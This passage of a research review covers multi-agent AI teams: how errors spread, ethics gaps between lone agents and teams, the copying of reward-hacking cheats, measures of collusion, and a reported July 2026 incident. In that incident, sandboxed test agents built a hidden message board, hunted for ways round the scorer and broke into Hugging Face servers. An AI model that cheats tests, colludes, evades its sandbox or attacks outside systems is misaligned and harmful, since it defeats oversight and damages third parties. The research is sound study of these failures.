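The position of the faulty agent made a large difference. In two systems organised around a manager, an error planted in the manager reached the whole team. An error planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of the team in one system and 15.9% in the other, because it could spread only if the manager adopted it. Huang and colleagues found a weaker effect. Teams with a faulty instruction-giver solved four to five percentage points fewer programming problems than teams with a faulty coder, a difference of only seven or eight problems out of 164.

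Xie and colleagues also argue that false consensus becomes harder to reverse with time. When they intervened at step 2, the team had produced 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 at step 6. But contaminated work would accumulate over time even if the consensus were no harder to reverse, so these figures show only that a later intervention leaves more work to redo.

Planting the error in an agent's standing instructions probably helped it spread, because an agent has little reason to doubt its own instructions. When the researchers instead inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final product in fewer than 12% of runs in most settings.

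Scoring can also make a mistake seem to spread between agents. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdrew his own earlier finding for this reason. He had teams of three agents plan a trip and gave the booking agent the wrong destination. When the agents could read one another's messages, the measured error rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554. But the language model that scored the outputs counted every mention of the wrong city as an error, including warnings that the booking agent had it wrong.

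Rodrigues then had three other models separate the claims agents made as their own from their reports of what another source had said. For the agents' own claims, the difference was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. By the three models' majority verdict, none of the 50 teammate outputs asserted the wrong destination, and 49 attributed it to another source. However, the agents' prompts included an instruction to flag discrepancies, and no human has yet checked the new labels. Xie and colleagues avoided counting rejected claims as assertions by excluding cases in which an agent explicitly rejected the claim.

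### Predicting which outputs are tainted

The effect of an error also depends on how many agents receive it directly. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of team on questions that require facts from several documents. When a factual error was in the material that all the agents shared, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. At the shop, a mistake in the original request would be like the first case, and a mistake in the tester's notes like the second.

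Their method, REPA, predicts how strongly a whole team will react to an error from measurements of its individual agents. Yu and colleagues run the same question with and without the error and measure how much each agent's input and output change. From these pairs they estimate how much of a change each agent passes on. In a simplified chain with one kind of error, the predicted change at the end is

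$$\hat{y} = m_3\,m_2\,m_1\,z$$

where $z$ is the change at the start and each $m$ is the fraction that an agent passes on. If the coder passes on 0.9 of an error, the reviewer 0.5 and the tester 0.4, then 0.18 of it remains. Where a team has several paths, REPA adds up their contributions, and it tracks four kinds of error at once.

REPA's ranking of experimental conditions by their sensitivity to errors had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.47 for a formula that linked the start directly to the end. REPA was only slightly better than the direct formula at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 to 0.26. It could therefore help the shop judge which of two designs is more sensitive to errors, but not estimate how many faulty links each would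 release.

Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, work with mistakes that agents made on their own. An agent that receives a wrong answer may pass it on or correct it, and one that receives a right answer may replace it with a wrong one. Their method, IE-Prop, reads the record of a finished run and estimates the chance $r_v$ that agent $v$'s output is wrong:

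$$r_v = \sigma\Bigl(b_v + \sum_p \bigl[(1-r_p)\,\delta^{0}_{pv} + r_p\,\delta^{1}_{pv}\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $b_v$ reflects the agent's own uncertainty, $r_p$ is the risk for each agent $p$ that sent it work, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the total into a probability. The effect of the exchange is $\delta^0$ if the sender was right and $\delta^1$ if it was wrong. Suppose the shop's reviewer has $b_v=-1$, $\delta^0=-1$ and $\delta^1=2$. If the coder has a 10% chance of being wrong, the reviewer's risk is about 15%. If the coder's chance is 80%, the reviewer's risk is about 60%. If the reviewer had clearly corrected the coder, $\delta^1$ would be negative, so a wrong sender would lower the estimated risk.

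Ganguly and colleagues score IE-Prop by how often it gives a wrong output a higher risk than a right one; guessing would score 0.5. Reading the exchange between agents raised the score by about 0.05 on average over reading only the last agent's text. IE-Prop scored only 0.49 to 0.53 with the smallest model on medical questions, but 0.78 to 0.89 on school mathematics with the largest model and the agents arranged in a hierarchy. The largest model had only 4 billion parameters. IE-Prop also needs a finished run, so it can flag outputs to recheck but can't stop an error as it spreads.

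### Reviewers that make the coder's mistakes

A reviewer is unlikely to catch an error that it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

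Suppose the shop's reviewer works out its own answer and approves the code if the two answers match. Suppose also that the reviewer is wrong on half of the problems the coder gets wrong. If their answers match in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the reviewer approves 30% of the coder's errors. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would approve about 17%.

A reviewer built on the same model as the coder would probably do worse. Two closely related models from Meta, one of which is the other's language model with vision added, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Switching the reviewer to an unrelated model therefore seems well worth doing. The choice of company matters less, since on the first leaderboard, sharing a company added only about two percentage points to the agreement between models of similar accuracy. The exact percentages may not carry over to code,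 which can be wrong in far more ways than the answer to a multiple-choice question.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a vote among three different models improves reliability. The models read official web pages on nine chemical substances, ten times each, and listed the hazard warnings. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 87, and a small Qwen model made 30 in 90. The majority vote was wrong once in 90. The vote filtered out nearly all of the weaker models' mistakes, but using GPT-5-mini alone would have worked at least as well.

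The step that combines the answers can also fail, like a hub. Adding agents cannot make the system fail less often than this step does. On Tunctürk and colleagues' estimates, a vote-counting step that failed 5% of the time would remove most of the vote's advantage over the middle model. The one wrong vote in the experiment happened because a call to Gemini failed and left only two models, one of which had missed a warning. Copies of the last agent also cannot remove an error that they all receive from an earlier agent. Nine substances are too few to give precise failure rates, but these two limits follow from the way the team is built.

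### Planted errors and natural ones

A planted-error experiment puts the error in every run, so it measures what share of errors survive but not how often they occur. To find out how many releases will be wrong, the shop would have to multiply that share by how often the error occurs. If 60% of misreadings reach the live site, a coder that misreads one brief in 50 spoils 1.2% of releases, and one that misreads one in five spoils 12%.

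Natural errors may also be easier or harder to catch than planted ones. Singh and Pawar made their false numbers with a program that changed figures at random, and they did not test changes smaller than 5%. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the coder may miss more of the coder's own mistakes than of these random ones. On the other hand, Huang and colleagues told their faulty agents to hide their errors, which an agent that errs by accident has no reason to do.

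*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of agent teams in which no errors had been planted. The median error entered 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A sample of failures leaves out runs in which an agent noticed the mistake and fixed it, so these figures can't show how often agents catch natural errors.

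*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a pattern in a live agent system that resembles the snowball. It records four incidents, over eight weeks, in which models turned error logs, old alerts and other stray text into confident fabrications, including software releases that did not exist. To estimate how common such cases are, researchers would need to check a random sample of all runs, including those that appeared to succeed.

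## Experiments on misconduct and collusion in agent teams

Researchers can plant misconduct in a team, as they do with errors. They put one example of cheating into a shared file, or open a private channel between two agents, and count how many agents then break a rule they follow when alone. They can also plant nothing and compare a team with a single agent on a task that gives both an incentive to break the rules.

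These experiments cover three problems. Suppose the online shop's head of engineering asks for the password-reset link and adds that the team mustn't store customers' email addresses. If the manager agent leaves this out of the coder's brief and the coder stores the addresses, the constraint has been lost without any agent deciding to break it. If the coder stores them because it found another agent's code doing so, the misconduct has spread by exposure. If the coder and reviewer agree to leave the stored addresses out of their reports, they are colluding.

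### The same model alone and as an organisation

In a paper from April 2026, later revised, Shen and colleagues gave the same model 12 tasks, first as a single agent and then as a team with roles. Ten of the tasks were client requests to a consultancy, each based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against companies, for instance over discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. In the team, managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and an instruction to simulate a discussion among them, so role-play alone is less likely to explain any difference between the two.

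The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager split the work into tickets and each coder needed another coder's approval. One task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation, using data in which false articles tended to get more views. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as a discharge. In both tasks, doing better on one goal meant doing worse on the other.

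Shen and colleagues scored the software by its results, such as the share of misinformation or of missed sepsis cases. Seven language models rated the proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics ratings followed a rubric adapted from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, so they measure how well a proposal fits that company's standard.

In the starkest example, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. It noted in its request that lower-income households and some minority communities were among its most profitable customers, because they often refinanced or paid late fees. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target them and instead proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. Shen and colleagues report that it scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, while the organisation of agents scored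 0.8 and 0.35. The organisation planned to find customers in low-income areas and encourage them to keep refinancing, with paperwork to defend the bank against regulators.

Across the ten consultancy tasks, the single agent's ethics score was 2.92 points higher than the organisation's. Refusals account for some of the gap, since a refusal gets close to full marks for ethics and single agents refused more often. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. The single agent averaged 6.86 when it refused and 5.75 when it complied, which implies that it refused or changed the subject in more than half of its runs. The gap was also large within individual tasks, which matters because the remaining runs might have been on milder ones. In the task about selling painkillers, for instance, the single agent's proposals averaged 5.16 and the organisation's 3.42.

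The business scores are harder to interpret. The rubric rewarded the most aggressive timeline and took marks off proposals that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one, so the marking created part of the trade-off between business and ethics. This doesn't affect the ethics gap.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how a group may lack a safety property that each of its members has. Opus 4.1 fits that description, since it usually refused the bank's request when it worked alone, but a team of Opus 4.1 copies fulfilled it.

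### How constraints and objections disappeared

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. In one run of the news task, the team's documentation stated the goal of minimising misinformation, but the ranking code, written by a different agent, put the articles most likely to be false at the top. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% of the single agent's.

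This may not have been misconduct. The same code would have made sense for listing suspect articles for a moderator to check, so the coder may have misunderstood what the ranking was for. A lost constraint can look like a decision to put views before accuracy when it is an ordinary error that a clearer brief would prevent.

Peer approval didn't reliably catch such problems. In another run, an agent with no instructions about misinformation devised a strategy that maximised it, then asked a second coder for approval. The second coder had written a more balanced algorithm for its own part of the system, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers in this team tended to run the existing tests and approve the ticket if the tests passed, but these tests didn't cover the constraint.

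In the consultancy, some agents noticed the ethical problem and objected. Agents with narrower jobs, such as financial projections, carried on with their work, ignored the objectors' emails and sometimes stopped writing to them. The agent that wrote the proposal therefore heard mostly from those still taking part. Before the Challenger launch, managers passed on a recommendation without the dispute behind it, whereas in the consultancy the objectors dropped out of the correspondence without any manager having to suppress their objections.

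Agents also helped one another. When one proposed something harmful, others often added safeguards or cautious wording instead of rejecting the proposal. The bank's compliance paperwork probably came about this way, since agents had raised ethical concerns about that plan.

These explanations are plausible, but transcripts can't establish that losing a constraint or excluding an objector caused the lower scores. Researchers could test the first explanation by putting the client's full request and the relevant rules into every agent's brief, and the second by sending every objection directly to the agent writing the proposal. If either change narrowed the gap, that would be much stronger evidence for the explanation it tested. An informal experiment in Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* had a similar result, with a team drifting into false beliefs about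 its situation while a single agent did not. The post speculates that agents rarely look beyond their job descriptions.

### A newer model narrowed the gap, a new structure did not

The gap depended heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, which was released three months after Opus 4.1 and tested specifically for safety when working as an agent. The table shows how much the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when an organisation replaced the single agent.

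| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | Not significantly different from Opus 4.1 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task, and most of the business advantage disappeared too. The gap remained on the news task, but both the single agent and the team recommended less misinformation than with Opus 4.1. The Opus 4.5 team probably did better on ethics there than the single Opus 4.1 agent, so a company could reduce harm by switching models even where a team still does worse than one agent. However, a few Opus 4.5 organisations produced proposals with very low ethics scores in the car plant and election tasks, which the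 averages don't show.

Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap about as large as Opus 4.1's. The two OpenAI models had no gap, for different reasons. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5 mini often failed to format its emails correctly, so its organisation struggled to function. The gap seems to appear only in models that behave well alone and can also work in a team.

Changing the structure made little difference. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents, different mixes of roles, and links that were hierarchical, hub-and-spoke, flat or random. Some agents also had prompts telling them to ignore ethics, and the share of such agents mattered most. Hierarchical and hub-and-spoke organisations scored slightly lower on both business and ethics, so these results give no sign that a manager at the top protects a team. But the 90 versions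 didn't systematically vary whether an agent had to check the final proposal against an ethical standard, which is the kind of manager or reviewer most worth testing.

Shen and colleagues say that simple review-based remedies failed to close the gap, but they report no results for them and elsewhere leave remedies to future work. The failed peer approvals are more informative for now, although those reviewers were coders with no particular duty to look for ethical problems.

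The model graders could also be a weakness if they reward cautious language. To check this, Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 proposals without knowing who wrote them, judging only what would happen if a company carried out the plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human scores were 0.72 for the single agent and 0.38 for the organisation, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the model graders. The human scores support the existence of the gap but suggest that the model graders may overstate it. The raters were members of the public rather than experts, and only one person rated each proposal, so it is unknown how often two people would have agreed. The software results don't depend on graders' judgement, because they come from running the programs.

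### How one cheat becomes many

An agent can also know the rule and break it because others have. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems that each had one test with a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, stop and report the faulty test, or cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer. The instructions forbade cheating of this kind, which is a form of reward hacking, meaning getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the marking.

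Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked, and preregistered the design and main analysis of each experiment. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic checker usually labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected".

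Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but in teams 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anyone's work. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who had an empty record and didn't receive the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. The first cheating therefore came from the sentence rather than from being in a team. The online shop might write the same sentence just to tell its coder that code goes live once the tests pass.

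Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of exposure, because teammates worked on the same problem, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads others to cheat too. Vaid's other experiments, including the one below, avoid this by planting the cheats.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
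|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example accounted for most of the effect. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models and in two small open models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This doesn't show that Anthropic's models resist the effect in general, because Opus 5.5 was the only one Vaid tested. In another 2026 study, which Vaid cites, Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

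Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or because it shows them a method that works. There is evidence for both. When Vaid changed only the label, far more agents copied an accepted cheat than a rejected or unlabelled one. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. But most agents still copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which they are unlikely to have taken as permission. Showing lone agents a cheat as a piece of code with no author or label also raised cheating, from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

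The habit could carry over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation for each job might therefore remove most of the carry-over, but it would also discard any useful experience from the old one.

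Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no code carried a label. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. The planted cheater doesn't account for all of that difference, because neighbours also see one another's honest failures. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those shown an empty record. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating stopped without any intervention.

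### What reviewers and warnings changed

In one experiment, Vaid replaced the automatic checker with a reviewer agent running on the same model as the workers. The reviewer was very good at spotting cheats and approved only 1 of 172. Even so, 59 of the 172 workers (34%) cheated after seeing the cheat in the record.

A third of the workers cheated after seeing a rejected cheat, but it isn't clear how many of the 59 would have cheated anyway. In the earlier teams, 33% of the agents had cheated before seeing anyone else's work, and the experiment had no matching group of workers who had a reviewer and saw no cheat. The experiment does show that a reviewer can judge nearly every cheat correctly while other agents go on cheating.

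The next agent can see from a rejection label that a cheat failed, but it can still read the code. Vaid suggests testing the effect of deleting rejected work from the record. The shop could go further and keep the coder's work out of the shared files until the reviewer approves it, but that would slow the team down and hide honest mistakes that the other agents could learn from.

Warnings from other agents reduced cheating, but much less once the record labelled the cheat as accepted. Without labels in the record, one planted cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A single warning in the team chat, naming the faulty test and the rule, reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2. But when the record already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. In the networks, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds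 when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

The wording or position of a warning may matter too. When an honest agent left a note in the record explaining why it had stopped work, the number of cheaters barely changed (78 of 84, compared with 81 without the note). An endorsement from the cheater had no effect, so agents weren't simply following whatever a teammate said in the chat.

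All of these problems were programming tasks with a faulty test and a small, easily recognised cheat. The shop's tester could face a similar problem if it found that the test for the reset link was broken and could not be passed honestly. The experiments are weaker evidence about misconduct that takes planning or hurts someone directly. For example, it is not yet known whether agents would copy a colleague who deceived a customer.

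### Measuring collusion by what the team loses

Vaid's agents copied one another without making any agreement. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies agreements between agents that are supposed to cooperate with the whole team. Its framework, first released in February 2026, gives agents joint problems such as dividing up software tickets, moving patients and supplies through hospitals, or scheduling meetings. A later version of the paper cites the July 2026 incident at OpenAI as a real example of agents coordinating towards a goal of their own.

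The framework scores how good each combination of choices is for the whole team. Let $F$ be that score, $x^*$ the choices the team would make in normal operation, $\tilde{x}_S$ the choices of a group $S$ of two or more agents, and $\bar{x}_{-S}$ the choices of everyone else. The group is colluding to degree $\Delta$ if

$$F(x^*) - F(\tilde{x}_S, \bar{x}_{-S}) \ge \Delta$$

If a team normally scores 100 and two agents' choices bring it down to 90, the loss is 10. Calculating this loss doesn't require guessing what the agents intended. But two agents who make an honest mistake can cause the same loss, so the loss alone isn't enough to identify collusion.

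Nakamura and colleagues therefore also measure who benefits. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition's advantage is

$$\text{advantage} = \text{average regret of the others} - \text{average regret of the coalition}$$

Suppose the shop's agents pick tickets from a list, and two of them take the easy ones they like best, so their regret is 0. If the other three could each have earned 4 more points with a better choice, the coalition's advantage is 4. A language model also reads the agents' messages and rates them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion, and these ratings can conflict with the evidence from the agents' actions.

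| | Actions favour the coalition | Actions do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages show a plan to collude** | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper" |
| **Messages show no such plan** | Hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

In the main experiment, two agents received a private channel but no instruction to collude. Across 19 models, the average rating of the messages rose by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition's average advantage rose by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the private channel had no reliable effect on what agents did. The advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance.

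Even the change in messages may be harmless. In an example that Nakamura and colleagues give of unprompted collusion, one agent tells another which task it is taking, suggests a suitable task for the other and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. Most workplaces would welcome this kind of coordination. The private channel also gave the two agents an extra chance to talk, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of more communication.

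The effect was clearer in one model, GPT-4.1 mini. Nakamura and colleagues ran it another 40 times, for 50 runs in all, and found that the private channel increased its coalition's advantage by 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. They chose this model because its first results looked high, which makes a chance result more likely, and they present the finding as exploratory.

When the researchers told two agents to maximise their own joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the messages became markedly more collusive in 15 as well. Some agents still planned to collude but then made choices that gained them little. Agents running on Kimi K2 did this on the software tickets. Letting them choose first helped little, even though better options were available, so the main obstacle seems to have been poor coordination, which a more capable model might overcome. In the runs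 without instructions to collude, however, larger models tended to act less collusively than smaller ones.

The model that rated the messages agreed moderately well with human raters on whether agents had colluded, but less well on whether they had tried to manipulate others. The human raters also disagreed more among themselves about manipulation. A monitor that reads only messages would flag plans that have no effect, while one that checks only results would mistake some bad luck for collusion.

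Roles mattered most when agents had instructions to do harm. In the hospital problem, one agent moves scarce supplies between hospitals, and each of the others runs a department. When a coalition that included the supply agent tried to damage the team's results even at its own expense, the team's loss was 0.16 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 in normal operation. When the coalition contained only departments, the loss was roughly 0.07 to 0.20. A manager agent that assigns work, or a release agent that publishes it, is in a similar position to the supply agent because the rest of the team can't easily work around it.

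### What a manager or reviewer could stop

A manager is well placed to prevent lost constraints, because it has the original request and writes the briefs. In the shop, it could repeat the rule about email addresses in every brief, including those for agents whose work seems unrelated. A reviewer could then check the finished feature against the request. The peer approvals in Shen and colleagues' software team were a weaker check, because the approver usually judged a ticket by tests that did not cover the constraint. Objections need a different safeguard, because giving the manager more authority makes things worse if it is among the agents that have stopped answering an objector. The shop would need software that sends objections to the head of engineering whatever the manager does. No experiment has yet tested either measure in a team like this.

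A reviewer can do more to stop cheating from spreading through exposure by acting before the team sees it than by acting afterwards. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which the agents can't write their code to fit. A manager could help by telling agents what to do when a test is wrong, and by withdrawing the test once someone reports it, which would remove the reason to cheat. The instruction alone may not be enough, because Vaid's cheaters already had permission to stop and explain.

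Collusion is the hardest of the three to leave to a manager or reviewer, because either could be part of it. An outside check worked in one test. Nakamura and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5.4 mini agents to collude, then had a monitor running on the same model read their private messages and report any collusion to the whole team. Over 40 paired runs, the coalition's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. Tirole's remedy for a corrupt supervisor requires someone to outbid the bribe, which wasn't necessary here. However, the monitor had to see every message, and the researchers already knew which agents to watch.

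Checking facts at the source helped with a related problem, in which several agents spread a false claim that a colleague was unavailable for meetings. Other agents believed the claim in 8 of 40 cases, but in none when all of them could see a tamper-proof record of the colleague's real availability. In the shop, the release agent would read the test log directly, so a coder and reviewer who agreed to falsely report a pass couldn't get code published just by saying it had passed.

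## What has been observed in agent teams at work

Experiments can isolate causes, but they use short tasks that researchers choose. Evidence from live systems covers longer and messier work. The largest case was an accident. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately formed a team and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

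### How isolated agents became an organisation

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible because the test's developers did not realise that the flaw can't be used in that way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

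OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents were nominally independent, but their sandboxes all got software packages from the same internal store, and agents could use the access that let them install packages to leave messages too. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

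The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. They found that by 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

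Agents had done something similar before. In May, during training, one left a note in the store asking others for a missing file, and the note grew into a message board. OpenAI accidentally erased that board when it rebuilt the store after an outage in early July. Agents had a new one the day after testing resumed.

OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of its multi-agent training, in which models learn to delegate work and talk to one another. This explanation is plausible, but a proper test would compare models trained with and without this kind of teamwork. The Cooperative AI Foundation says that how readily agents drop their own task for one that a group assigns is now an important question.

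### A coordinator that nobody appointed

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The founder gave it a file of notes. The new agent wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning work to others.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. These figures are rough because they combine counts from two ways of recognising an assignment. Agents also passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the share among all agents on the board could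 plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

The result looked like a hierarchy, but the agent at its head had no formal power and couldn't end another agent's run, cut its budget or change its score. Its influence probably came from its long budget, the founder's notes and a plan that other agents found useful. Leadership also shifted during the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that first ran commands on the company's servers became one of the main coordinators and assigned others to different "lanes" of work. The earlier coordinator contributed some assignments, then seemed to lose interest when they produced nothing useful.

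The investigators' AI tools classed 11 agents as the attack's most important coordinators. All 11 had stopped running by early on 12 July, and the attack lost momentum. The group may have depended on these coordinators, but losing them may not have been the main reason for the slowdown. Many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, and the attack had produced little that helped with the test.

The organisation was also based on a mistaken belief about how the test was scored. Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to generate correct flags without solving the tasks. However, some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. The founder told its successor this, and the coordinator then organised hundreds of agents to find a way around the check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so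 an agent could have passed by submitting the flag.

This was partly a shared error, since any agent that read the paper might have drawn the same conclusion. It was also error propagation, because newcomers learned of the supposed check from agents already on the board. The agents didn't learn of the mistake from experience, because each one stopped running once it submitted its answer and so couldn't tell the others whether it had passed.

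### Owners, holds and vetoes

Agents soon interfered with one another's work, and they developed rules to prevent this. An agent could become the "owner" of a file or a line of work. It could also use "HOLD" to ask others to wait or "VETO" to block a proposal.

In one team, only the owner of a shared file was supposed to replace it. The file disappeared and the owner didn't respond. A second agent weighed breaking the rule against leaving the file missing, and looked up what a teammate had done in a similar case. It then announced a countdown and, when nobody objected, uploaded its own copy. The owner later returned, thanked the second agent and held off on making changes.

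| Rule | When it worked | When it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The second agent gave notice before replacing the owner's file | An agent found that someone had overwritten its team's files |
| Hold | Agents waited while a lead agent prepared its next step | One group kept blocking another's work and ignored its requests to pause |
| Veto | An agent dropped a plan after another objected | An agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, then went ahead |
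| Signed messages | Agents checked that an instruction came from the agent it named | An agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature |

The last rule dates from 13 July, when agents began to add cryptographic signatures to their messages after one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages.

No software enforced these rules, so they worked only when agents chose to follow them. Most of them also governed who should do something and when, not whether it should be done. The clearest exception was the veto that led an agent to drop its plan. The agent had asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset from an account it could reach through a hacked system. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, although the same agent had apparently supplied the stolen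 credentials for the attack.

Some agents treated the board as the authority to report concerns to. The investigators searched all their transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human about the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, none of which did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to reach anyone, although they hadn't looked for a way.

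### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so the coordinator assigned long-running agents to recruit volunteers whose budgets had nearly run out. Many of these candidates believed they had already lost, because they had seen a flag obtained by cheating and expected the imaginary check to disqualify them. One recruit agreed and then tried to postpone its experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The recruit apparently went ahead with the experiment.

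In an earlier case, an agent followed another's suggestion to try something that might shut it down permanently. Its transcript ends right after the attempt. Others on the board waited for it to report back, then warned everyone not to repeat the attempt.

Wijk and colleagues saw little of the free riding that Holmstrom's model of teams predicts. Agents gave away discoveries that could not help their own task, and some wrote in their reasoning that they were doing so for their "peers" or the "collective". This doesn't refute the model, which assumes that members give up something they value when they work. An agent that expects to fail anyway gives up almost nothing by sacrificing its task. Agents with more at stake did weigh what they might lose. One that had proposed a kind of experiment for the group removed its own version minutes before submitting, because the risk to its task seemed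 too high.

### Why nine in ten joined the attack

The attack began as another attempt to learn about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. The next morning, the same agent showed it could extract private data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents switched to this work. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents eventually ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

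Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them took part, some perhaps only briefly. To find out why, the investigators had AI tools read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and label every motive they found:

| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
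| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
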